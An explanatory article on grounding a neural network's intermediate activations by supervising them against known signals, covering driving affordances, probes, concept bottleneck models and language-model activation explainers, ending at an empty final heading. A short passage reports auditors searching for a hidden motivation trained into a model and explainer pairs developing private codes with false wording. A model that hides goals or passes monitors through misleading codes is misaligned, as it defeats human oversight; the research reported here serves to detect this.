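# Grounding a neural network's internal messages by supervising them against signals of known meaning

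## What it means to ground a latent message

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a steering angle, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers don't normally choose what the intermediate numbers stand for, but grounding lets them do so for at least some of those numbers. During training, they add a penalty for any mismatch between certain intermediate numbers and a signal whose meaning people already know, which may be a human label, a variable in a simulator, a step of an algorithm or a sentence. If the method works, people can tell what those numbers stand for without having to decode them. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, groups of communicating agents, networks that learn algorithms and, more recently, language models.

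### Activations, training and messages

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The lists computed for a particular input are the network's activations. Language models work the same way, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses "activations" for the long lists of numbers that the company's model, Claude, computes between receiving a user's words and producing its own.

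Training sets a network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network built at the chipmaker NVIDIA that used about 250,000 weights to compute a steering command from a single front-camera image. Each training image came with the command that a human driver had given. The training program squared the difference between the network's command and the driver's, and worked out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower this error. It then moved every weight a little in the direction that lowered the error, and went on to the next images. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the error it lowers is called the loss. A loss that measures mistakes in the network's final output is a task loss.

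With less than a hundred hours of driving data, the NVIDIA car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip through Monmouth County, New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Although the team had trained the network only on steering, its early-layer activations for a picture of an unpaved road clearly showed the road's outline. The team also noted that a network trained this way can't be cleanly divided into a part that detects features and a part that steers.

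An activation is a *latent message* when one part of a system produces it and another part uses it. This definition covers every layer, since each feeds the next, so the term is most useful at a bottleneck, where the receiving part gets only a few numbers. The driving system in *NTR* (2026), for example, compresses camera images into a small set of vectors and discards the detailed image features, so the planner receives only the compressed vectors. The two parts can also be separate agents. In *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), simulated cars that could not see each other learned to avoid a collision by exchanging vectors of 64 numbers.

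### A camera module and a driving controller

A camera module might look at the road and send four numbers to a controller, which brakes and steers. The engineers would like the third number to mean "pedestrian ahead", so it should be close to 1 if there is a pedestrian and close to 0 if there isn't.

Training on driving errors alone will not fix what each number means. Suppose the controller brakes with a force of five times the third number. A module that sends the negative of that number, paired with a controller that multiplies by minus five, would brake identically in every situation and have the same task loss. The module could also mix its quantities, sending pedestrian evidence plus road curvature as one number and pedestrian evidence minus road curvature as another. The controller could then recover the pedestrian evidence by averaging the two. These codes can all produce the same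 driving errors, so the errors give gradient descent no basis for selecting one. A theorem establishes the general version of this point for networks that learn without labels. Andreas and colleagues make the same observation about their cars, which might report exact coordinates at every step or might only announce when they enter and leave the intersection.

A network's activations can hold useful information even when nobody has assigned them meanings. In *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) trained an image encoder only to predict an expert driver's actions, using about 50 hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. They then froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its activations to detect hazards in a town the encoder had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed hazards and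 false alarms, the classifier scored 81 for vehicles, 75 for red lights and 47 for pedestrians. The same test on an encoder without that training gave 50, 42 and 26. Learning to predict the expert's actions had therefore made a good deal of information about vehicles and traffic lights available to a linear classifier, but less about pedestrians. The encoder may have discarded the information about pedestrians, or it may hold it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

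CARLA places every pedestrian in the simulation, so it can record for each image whether one stands in front of the car. That record serves as a *grounding signal*. The engineers add a second penalty, an *auxiliary loss*, for any difference between the third number and the record, and gradient descent lowers the two losses together. A multiplier on the auxiliary loss sets how much a mismatch with the record counts relative to a driving mistake. A module that uses the flipped code, sending minus one for a pedestrian, still drives as well as before, but the auxiliary loss now penalizes it for not matching the record.

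The third number takes its meaning from the record, not from the English phrase an engineer writes beside it. Xiao and colleagues use a variable called "pedestrian hazard", which equals 1 when a pedestrian is in the car's lane less than 10 metres away and 0 otherwise. It is therefore 0 for a child on the kerb about to step out, and for a man in the lane 11 metres away. Reading 0 as "no pedestrian ahead" would be wrong in both cases, even if training had gone perfectly.

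Driving researchers have built systems much like this one for years. They call the named quantities *affordances*, meaning properties of the scene that limit what the driver can do, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, traces their use as an intermediate layer to a system called DeepDriving. Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, chose six: a hazard that calls for an emergency stop, a red light, the speed limit on a sign, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centre line. They recorded about 240,000 simulator images with the true value of all six, trained a network on the sum of the six errors, and passed its predictions to a controller that they had designed by hand. Their network never received a driving error at all. The camera module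 in the running example receives both kinds, which is the more interesting case because the two can pull against each other. (When a network computes its final prediction from a layer of supervised units of this sort, researchers call it a concept bottleneck model.)

### Reading a finished network

Grounding changes the network, while another family of methods tries to work out what a trained network's activations mean without changing it. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same claim, such as "this activation means pedestrian".

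The simplest such method is the *probe*, a small model fitted to predict a known property from the activations of an already trained network. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) credits linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. The linear classifier of Xiao and colleagues was a probe because they trained only the classifier and kept the encoder frozen.

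Probes can reveal problems in a model's representations even when the model behaves well. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to several driving models to predict where a neighbouring vehicle would be one to four seconds later. The models drove well on the usual scores, but in near-collisions, information about the relevant vehicle tended to appear in the activations too late to help much with planning.

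A probe alone cannot establish that the network uses the information it decodes. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that probes find correlations. They reserve the term "intrinsic" for components that lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Jeon and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by overwriting mistaken predictions in the activations with correct ones. The car's planned path, decoded by another probe, often shifted to a safer course, which is evidence that the internal plan depends on the internal prediction. It is weaker evidence that the car would drive more safely, since they measured the improvement in decoded plans.

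A probe needs a list of properties to look for. Andreas and colleagues tried to avoid needing such a list by translating messages into words. They reasoned that a vector and a phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker is seeing. For each message, their method estimates the probability, given that message, of each situation the speaker could be in. It then picks the human phrase whose probabilities are closest, on average, across the contexts in which the messages occur. The human phrases for the driving game came from nearly 400 games between paid volunteers.

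The translations beat a more conventional method, but in the driving game they recovered only a little of the information in the agents' vectors. Listeners had to guess which of two situations the speaker had been in, so chance was 0.50. Agents that read each other's vectors directly scored 0.85. A simulated human listener scored 0.77 on human messages but 0.57 on translations of the agents' messages. Much of what the vectors carried seems to have had no good counterpart among the phrases people had used, although the authors note that messages alone often don't identify the situation in this game.

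*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a frozen language model. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation from the original model into a paragraph of text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that text. The pair is scored on how close the reconstruction comes, and after training the reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The score doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation represents. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise drift away from that style.

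These natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have proved useful for auditing models. In one test, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model, without seeing the training data that instilled it. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in under 3% without them. But the explanations NLAs produce contain made-up details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and check them against other evidence.

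Later work suggests that the problem is the score itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. The experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations, but only 56 to 64% against fluent rivals that changed one to four of its claims to false ones. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that standard training makes the explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported detail. Chen's alternative objective keeps the gain and slows the growth of unsupported detail, so this trade-off may be avoidable.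 Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also report fewer false claims with their extensions, though they find that long training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks.

Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the most direct connection to grounding. He used toy worlds where he knew the true content of every activation. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the wording was false but the reconstructor still relied on it. The effect mostly disappeared when he substituted a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's text. A code only has to work for its reader, so English words can have the same problem as the camera module's four numbers.

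His remedy was to leave the reader unchanged and add an auxiliary loss to the language model's training. Small linear probes predicted chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors were added to the model's loss. When this was tried on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words as targets, newly trained probes could detect those words almost perfectly. The model's own prediction loss rose by about 0.010 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), with a margin of error that includes zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats. A newly trained verbalizer still stated the chosen content correctly less than half the time, so making information available to a probe does not guarantee that a text explanation will convey it.

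### The symbol grounding problem

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "grounding" for an older and deeper question. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, when their meaning seems to come entirely from the people who interpret them. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of an unknown language finds only more unknown words, and can keep looking words up without ever learning what any of them refers to. Harnad argued that some symbols must connect to the world through the senses and action, so that the system can pick out the things they stand for.

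Training the pedestrian unit does not settle that question. The unit gets its meaning from a record, and the record gets its meaning from the people who defined "pedestrian hazard" and wrote the simulator accordingly. Harnad would call such a meaning borrowed. One could reply that the module is connected to the street through a camera and does pick out pedestrians. The engineering doesn't depend on whether that counts as meaning in Harnad's sense. An engineer wants to know whether the number reliably indicates a pedestrian, and can check that against the record.

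### What can still go wrong

A unit can match its label accurately and still encode other information. Suppose that after training, the pedestrian unit agrees with the simulator on 99% of new images, but outputs 0.97 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.93 for one on a wet road. Any sensible threshold would count both outputs as correct, but the exact value also indicates whether the road is wet. Researchers call this extra information leakage, and a controller can learn to use it.

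The rest of the system may not use the message the way its label suggests. The controller might brake based on a combination of the other three numbers instead of the pedestrian unit. The driving would look the same, but the unit an engineer was monitoring would have no effect on the brakes. The engineer can check for this by setting the unit to 1 on an empty road and seeing whether the car brakes, a test researchers call an intervention.

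Finally, constraining a message to have a known meaning may limit the network's performance. The NVIDIA team argued in 2016 that people choose intermediate targets because they are easy to interpret, which "doesn't automatically guarantee maximum system performance". In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and Yeres (2017) found that their network responded to bushes along the edge of the road, which few engineers would have put on a list of four quantities.

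The driving results don't show how much grounding reduces performance, because the systems differ in too many other ways. In regular traffic in an unfamiliar town, the affordance-based system of Xiao and colleagues completed 61% of its trips. One system without named intermediate quantities completed 49%, but on an older and easier version of the simulator. Another completed 94%, but it had learned from a teacher network that needed far more detailed labels.

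Waymo, which has cars on the road, uses both learned vectors and explicit outputs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange vectors whose format is left to training, and that also produce explicit objects, attributes and road elements. The company uses the explicit outputs for safety checks while the car drives.

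## How an auxiliary loss ties a message to a meaning

Gradient descent lowers a single number, so the engineers add the camera module's two penalties together:

L = L_task + λ L_ground

Here L is the total loss, and L_task is the task loss, the squared difference between the controller's command and the human driver's. L_ground is the auxiliary loss, the mismatch between the message and its grounding signal. If the message has several supervised units, L_ground is usually the sum of one mismatch per unit. The engineers choose the multiplier λ before training, and one unit of mismatch adds as much to the total loss as λ units of task loss.

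*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) gives this weighted sum as the training objective for networks with human-labelled concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses it unchanged. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the concept loss and adds a task loss for each classifier that reads the first 8, 16, 32 or more concepts in a ranked list.

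### One training step

The pedestrian unit adds up weighted inputs from the layer before it and applies a function that maps the sum, z, to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that for one image z is 0, so the unit's output p is 0.5, and the label from the simulator's record is 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, is −log p when the label is 1, which gives 0.69 here. Training uses the gradient of this loss, the rate at which the loss changes as z rises. With this function and loss, the gradient equals the output minus the label, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A negative gradient means that raising z lowers the loss, so the auxiliary loss alone would push the unit's output up towards the label.

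The task loss may push z the other way. Perhaps the human driver barely braked in this image because the pedestrian was about to clear the lane, while the controller is braking hard. A weaker pedestrian signal would have brought the controller's command closer to the driver's, so the task gradient on z is positive, say +0.3, and the total gradient is 0.3 − 0.5λ.

With λ = 0.2 the total is +0.2. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so z falls and the unit moves away from its label. With λ = 1 the total is −0.2 and the unit moves towards its label. The two losses balance at λ = 0.6. If z moved by the full size of the gradient, the output would go to about 0.45 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. (A real training program doesn't move z directly. It passes the total gradient back through the layers and adjusts the weights that produced z, which also changes the unit's output on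 other images.)

The label loss has gradient p − 1, so its pull on the unit weakens as the output p approaches the label. If the task gradient stayed at +0.3, the unit would settle where λ(1 − p) = 0.3, which gives an output of 0.7 for λ = 1 and 0.97 for λ = 10. With λ = 0.2, the label's pull could never exceed 0.2, so the unit would not settle and its output would fall towards 0. In practice the task gradient differs from image to image and changes as the controller learns. The controller might learn to brake more gently for the same signal, which would remove the conflict. If the conflict persists, no finite λ brings the unit's output all the way to its label.

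### Bottleneck or side head

In the running example, the supervised numbers form a bottleneck because they are the controller's only input. The auxiliary loss therefore acts on the same values the controller reads.

Engineers can also leave the message wide, with a couple of thousand unlabelled numbers, and attach a side head, which is a small extra network that reads the message and predicts the label. During training, gradients from the head's errors flow back through the message, so the message comes to hold the information used to predict the label. The controller reads the message but not the head's prediction, so engineers can delete the head after training without changing how the car drives.

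A side head is like a probe, except that its errors also train the network it reads. Dingeto's remedy for misleading explanations used side heads in this sense, because it trained small probes together with a language model. A side head gives people less than a bottleneck does. They know that a particular small computation can recover "pedestrian ahead" from the message, but no single number in the message stands for it. The output also doesn't depend on the head's prediction, so overwriting that prediction has no effect on it.

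Robotics has a current example. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus-VLA*, wanted a humanoid robot to learn partly from first-person videos of people handling objects. Human hands and robot arms look and move differently, so the team supervised the network on things that both kinds of recording have in common. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) processes the camera view and the instruction, followed by one extra learned input. The 2,048 numbers that the model computes at that last position are the latent message. Four side heads read it:

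- a text head describes the current step of the task in words
- a location head predicts boxes around the object to move and its destination
- a motion head predicts where both wrists will be over the next 16 frames
- a contact head predicts whether and where the hands will touch the object

Other pretrained models produced most of these labels automatically, and the team discarded recordings whose labels failed its quality checks. The grounding signals therefore contain any errors from those models that the checks missed. The total loss is the loss on the robot's movements plus λ = 0.1 times the sum of the four auxiliary losses, which have equal weight. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept the heads small, because a large head could compute the answer from raw information in the message, and the message would then need to change less.

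The robot doesn't run any of the four heads when it acts. Its movement module receives the supervised message of 2,048 numbers along with all the other visual and language features.

On a benchmark of 24 simulated tasks, a robot trained without the four losses succeeded 72.4% of the time. Adding the losses without the dedicated message raised this to 75.7%, and adding the message raised it to 78.3%. Adding human videos to the full system's training raised it further, to 80.2%. With the videos but without the four losses, the robot succeeded only 71.8% of the time after the same exposure to robot data, and 76.3% after longer training. The labels clearly helped the robot, but it's harder to tell which of them the movement module uses. For example, whether the robot used the location head's predicted box to reach for the right cup can't be determined from the success rate.

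Guan and colleagues also tested what information the message contains. They took a frame from a human recording and looked for the robot frame with the most similar message. The two frames showed the same stage of the task (approach, grasp, transport or place) 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they started from a robot frame and searched the human frames, the stages matched 76% of the time. The test was small, with only one human task and one robot task.

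### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

By 2009, researchers had built bottlenecks of named properties for recognising faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with a method that applies to almost any network. The method resizes one layer to have exactly one unit per concept and adds a loss that matches each unit to its concept's label. The resulting model is f(g(x)), where g computes the concepts from the input x and f computes the answer from the concepts alone. Concept labels are needed only in training, because the finished model predicts the concepts itself.

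They compared three training schedules, which differ in how much the task loss can do to the message.

In independent training, the engineers train the camera module and the controller separately, then connect them. The camera module learns to match the simulator's records, and the controller learns to drive from those records, so the task gradient of +0.3 never reaches the pedestrian unit. The drawback is that the controller has trained only on correct values of 0 or 1 for a pedestrian, but once connected to the camera module, it can receive 0.7 or an incorrect 1.

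Sequential training removes that mismatch. Engineers train the camera module first, freeze it, and then train the controller on its actual outputs. The task loss still can't change the message, but the controller can adapt to the message's flaws, for instance by giving less weight to a unit that is often wrong.

Joint training trains both parts at once to lower the full weighted sum. The +0.3 now reaches the unit, and λ determines whether it outweighs the auxiliary loss. Koh and colleagues present this as a benefit, since the network can refine its version of a concept in whatever way improves the final answer. It also lets the network put information into the units that the labels don't define, which a later section covers. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and as λ grows very large, it behaves like sequential training.

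### The bird and knee experiments

The first test used 36,369 data points from knee X-rays. The model had to predict ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and use them to grade the severity of a patient's osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The second test used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The model had to predict 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and use them to identify the species.

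Koh and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network without concept labels, and another that used the labels to train a side head. The knee columns below give the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that weights large mistakes more heavily. The bird columns give the percentage of wrong answers. For the plain end-to-end network, the concept errors come from probes.

| Training | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird attributes |
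|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| End-to-end with side head | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential and joint versions were slightly better than the end-to-end network. On the bird task, the joint model made about one-seventh more mistakes than the end-to-end network, and the other two training schedules did considerably worse. The paper calls the models comparable, but the gaps are larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

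The loss of accuracy seems to have come from requiring the layer's 112 units to match the named attributes while giving the classifier no other input. The concept labels themselves didn't hurt, since the network that received them through a side head made the fewest errors on birds. The layer's narrowness wasn't the problem either, since the end-to-end network in the table also passes everything through 112 units, and removing that layer only changed its error from 17.5% to 17.3%.

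Joint training didn't make the bird attribute predictions less accurate, probably because of how the team prepared the labels. The original labels were noisy, so the team took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". The species therefore determines all 112 labels, and a gradient that improves the species prediction will often improve the attribute predictions too. The knee labels describe individual patients, and on that data joint training predicted the concepts slightly less accurately than the other schedules did.

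The majority vote also matters for the headline accuracy. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained a concept bottleneck on the raw labels of individual photographs, using only the first 25 species, and it identified 39.6% of the birds. This figure is rough because it comes from a single run on about 1,400 images, but it suggests that the 2020 results depended heavily on the cleaned labels.

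Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. A published λ means little without the loss formula, because the formula determines how much weight the concepts get in total. In theirs, λ multiplies the sum of the concept losses, so the concept term is about 1.1 times the average concept loss for the 112 bird concepts and 10 times for the ten knee concepts. When the team tried λ = 0.01 on knees, the units no longer matched the true concepts as well.

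Later researchers treat λ as a setting that can change a study's conclusions. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that its results "highly depend" on λ. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models on coloured shapes with λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 to measure how unlabelled information grows as the concept loss weakens.

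Two further results from 2020 favour the bottleneck. On the knee data, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as the end-to-end network trained on all of it. For the bird data, Koh and colleagues built a version in which each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the three bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute like "black wings", so it occurs against many backgrounds in training. The background is therefore a poorer clue to the attribute than to the species. They call this a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to give the same protection.

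### The schedules in recent benchmarks

Researchers haven't settled on one training schedule. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of labelling errors, uses independent training for its main experiments, while *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses joint training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states the usual view that joint training often classifies best but its concepts can drift from their intended meanings, and that sequential training is a compromise. Chen and colleagues train jointly by default, and report that a strictly sequential version of their model still does well when it uses only a few concepts.

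Bird-classification accuracy under sequential training has not obviously improved since 2020. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 73.0% with the standard cross-entropy loss, while Koh and colleagues' error rate implies 75.7%. The set-ups may differ in other ways, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

The 2026 benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues uses artificial data, so they know exactly which concepts matter. In one task, a network classifies small pictures of cartoon robots into two types, which differ in features such as the shape of the head and feet. An end-to-end network got 88% right. An independently trained concept bottleneck with the seven correct concepts got 84.5%, partly because its detector did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees.

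The team then replaced the correct list with one that annotators might plausibly have written from a limited sample. It included six specific foot shapes but missed four others that appeared in the test. The same kind of model dropped to 77.6%. The energy-based concept bottleneck model, which trains its concept and label predictions jointly, scored 87.3% with the correct list and 74.0% with the incomplete one. The two models differ in architecture as well as training schedule, so we can't tell from these scores which schedule is better.

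A follow-up test on the energy-based model is more informative about the auxiliary loss. The team retrained the model on the incomplete list with the weight of the concept terms set to zero, and accuracy rose by about 8 points, with a gain in all four repetitions. Before anyone corrects its concepts, this model predicts the label from an encoding of the image, not from the concepts. Learning to report an incomplete set of concepts had therefore lowered accuracy by making the encoding less useful for the task, not by forcing the prediction through a bottleneck.

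Their second task gave the opposite result. A network had to judge whether a completed Sudoku board was valid, and could pass the board to a human when it was unsure. The concepts were the 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. With a target of 99% accuracy on the boards each network kept, the independently trained bottleneck kept about 80% of all boards and the end-to-end network kept under 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues think this is probably because the bottleneck learns each rule separately, whereas the end-to-end network has to discover all the rules from one valid-or-invalid label per board, with only 600 boards to train on.

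The loss in performance from grounding seems to depend mostly on how well the concept list fits the task. For Sudoku the concepts define the answer, and for knees they nearly do. The incomplete list of robot parts left out foot shapes that the answer depended on.

### What each kind of loss fixes

The form of the auxiliary loss also affects what a unit comes to mean, since each form has a different ideal output.

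Cross-entropy on a yes-or-no label is lowest when the unit outputs the probability that the label is 1, given the input. If a well-trained pedestrian unit outputs 0.7, the simulator recorded a hazard in 70% of scenes that look like this one. In the bird data, all birds of a species share the same label, so a unit called "black wings" estimates whether the bird belongs to a species whose members mostly have black wings. The unit can therefore be right even when the photograph doesn't show the wings.

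The next part of the network can take the unsquashed sum z as input instead of the probability, as the classifier did in Koh and colleagues' bird models with sequential or joint training. When they connected the joint model's classifier to the probabilities instead, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squashing the values makes training harder.

Replacing cross-entropy can change task accuracy even when concept predictions hardly improve. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* tested a preference-based loss with sequential training on a dataset of celebrity faces. Task accuracy rose from 29.7% to 32.5%, while the score for detecting concepts rose only from 0.879 to 0.880. The paper hypothesizes that the new loss gives the classifier better estimates of uncertainty.

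For a continuous quantity such as distance, the usual choice is squared error. It fixes the unit as well as the direction, so an output of 12 means 12 metres. But when several values are possible, their average minimises the expected squared error. If a blurred shape could equally well be a pedestrian at 4 metres or a signpost at 20, the loss favours an output of 12, even though neither object would be there. Guan and colleagues use a related loss for the wrist paths, which treats small errors like squared error and penalises large ones less steeply.

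The target can also be a score from another model. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses squared error to train each unit to reproduce a pretrained vision-language model's similarity score for an image and a phrase. This needs no human labels. The unit then represents how well the phrase matches the image according to that model, which may or may not track whether the property is present.

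Tapli and colleagues also found that such targets can have almost no effect on the final answer. Several well-known designs use one linear layer to compute the concept scores from the image's features and another to classify the image from those scores. Two linear layers in a row amount to one, so with enough units the classifier can behave as if the concepts weren't there. When they replaced the concept names with random strings of letters, the linear models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class dataset. They fix this by putting a simple nonlinear function between two layers in the part that computes the concepts. The layers then no longer amount to one, and the choice of concepts affects accuracy.

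A teacher's vector is the loosest target in common use. The teacher is another trained network, and the auxiliary loss penalises the distance or angle between the latent message and a vector the teacher computes. Researchers have used such targets for the hidden reasoning steps of language models. A distance loss fixes every coordinate of the message, while an angle loss fixes only its direction. If a trainable layer sits between the message and the target, the message only has to be something that layer can convert into the teacher's vector. In all these cases the message means whatever the teacher's vector means, so people can interpret the message only as well as they can interpret that vector.

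## Why labels make a message readable, and how many it takes

Training on driving errors alone leaves the camera module free to mix pedestrian evidence with road curvature. A short calculation shows why no number of unlabelled images can rule out such mixtures, so engineers can't simply let the network find the natural quantities by itself and then work out which is which.

### The rotation argument

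Suppose two factors determine an image: the curvature of the road, a, and the brightness of the scene, b. They vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network compresses each image into two numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them, without any labels. The engineers would like the two numbers to be a and b. Rotating that code by 45 degrees gives a different one:

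v₁ = (a + b)/√2 and v₂ = (b − a)/√2

The new numbers v₁ and v₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of b and a, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so v₁ and v₂ are again two independent standard normals. The half of the network that rebuilds the image can recover a as (v₁ − v₂)/√2 and b as (v₁ + v₂)/√2, so it can produce the same images with the same frequencies.

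The two codes fit any collection of images equally well, but only one is easy to read. In the rotated code, half of each number's variance comes from curvature and half from brightness, so v₁ = 1.41 could come from a sharp bend in average light (a = 2, b = 0) or a straight road in glaring sun (a = 0, b = 2).

Other angles work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such codes. The same method works for independent factors with other continuous distributions, because each factor can be stretched into a normal distribution before they are rotated together and then stretched back.

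Francesco Locatello and several co-authors proved a general version of this in 2019. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) restates the result. Without labels, a learner cannot learn a disentangled representation (one in which each unit follows a single factor) unless it has inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some codes over others. The theorem assumes that at least two factors vary independently and that the learner sees only the observations. A particular network may still learn the unrotated code because of its architecture or training procedure, but in practice that seems to be a matter of luck. The unsupervised methods the paper reviews give very uneven results, and it is hard to tell the good runs from the bad ones without labels.

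A representation is identifiable if the data and the training signal determine it, except for specified changes that don't make it harder to read, such as reordering the units. The rotated code is not identifiable, because a rotation does make it harder to read.

### What a label adds

Now give each image a label for its curvature, and add the squared difference between the first unit and that label to the loss. If the code is rotated by an angle θ, the first unit is a·cos θ + b·sin θ, and its expected squared error is

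(1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ = 2 − 2 cos θ

This is 0 for the unrotated code and about 0.59 at 45 degrees. Every rotation rebuilds the images equally well, so only the label error distinguishes them. Any positive λ is therefore enough in this idealised case, but in the earlier braking example λ had to be large enough to outweigh the task loss.

The unlabelled images already narrow the possible codes to a family of equivalent ones, so the label only has to pick out one member of that family. This is the main reason a few labels can help a lot, at least when the images have narrowed the codes that far.

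### Alignment with a person's concepts

A unit can match its label and still confuse the person reading it. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) treat interpretability as a relation, which they call alignment, between a machine's variables and a particular person's concepts.

They explain it with a game in which a person has one knob for each concept she understands, such as an object's colour or shape, and a display of the machine's variables. She turns one knob at a time and watches the display. If she can work out which variable goes with the knob, she can give that variable the knob's name.

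A variable must meet two conditions for this to work. First, it must depend on only one concept, so that it stays the same when she holds that concept fixed and changes everything else. The rotated v₁ fails this condition because it changes with two knobs. Second, the variable's average value must either keep rising or keep falling as she turns its concept's knob in one direction. A unit that outputs 0.3 for small objects, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.1 for large ones depends only on size, but it would be hard to use. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so a perfectly disentangled code can still be unreadable if it fails the second.

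Alignment requires more than high label accuracy. A pedestrian unit may match nearly all its labels even if its exact value also reveals a wet road, but it fails the first condition because its value changes when someone turns the "wet road" knob. (The next section covers such extra information.) Accuracy also depends on which combinations of concepts occur in the test images. If nearly all the pedestrians in those images are on zebra crossings, a unit that detects zebra crossings will score well on the pedestrian label. Turning the pedestrian and crossing knobs separately would show that the unit responds to crossings rather than pedestrians.

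Whether a label makes a message readable also depends on who is reading it. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to the patient. Marconato and colleagues also warn that an annotation from an existing dataset may have a familiar name but not the meaning the reader expects. For example, even if the unit reproduced the driving label "pedestrian hazard" perfectly, a safety engineer who didn't know about the label's 10-metre cut-off could misinterpret the unit's output.

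Some concepts need more than one number. A machine might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of it as left-right and up-down. Marconato and colleagues allow this kind of mixing within a block of related variables, as long as the person can predict how the block will respond. They don't allow mixing unrelated concepts, such as the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky. They also cover cases where one concept causally affects another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so when someone changes the temperature, an aligned colour variable should change too.

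Whether a person can predict a block's response depends on that person's knowledge, and no formula settles it. Marconato and colleagues propose user studies. The experiments below instead use scores computed from the true factors, which can show that a unit follows one factor but can't show that anyone found it easier to understand. (Andreas and others did put agents' words in front of human guessers, as the section on communicating agents describes.)

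### What a hundred labels can do

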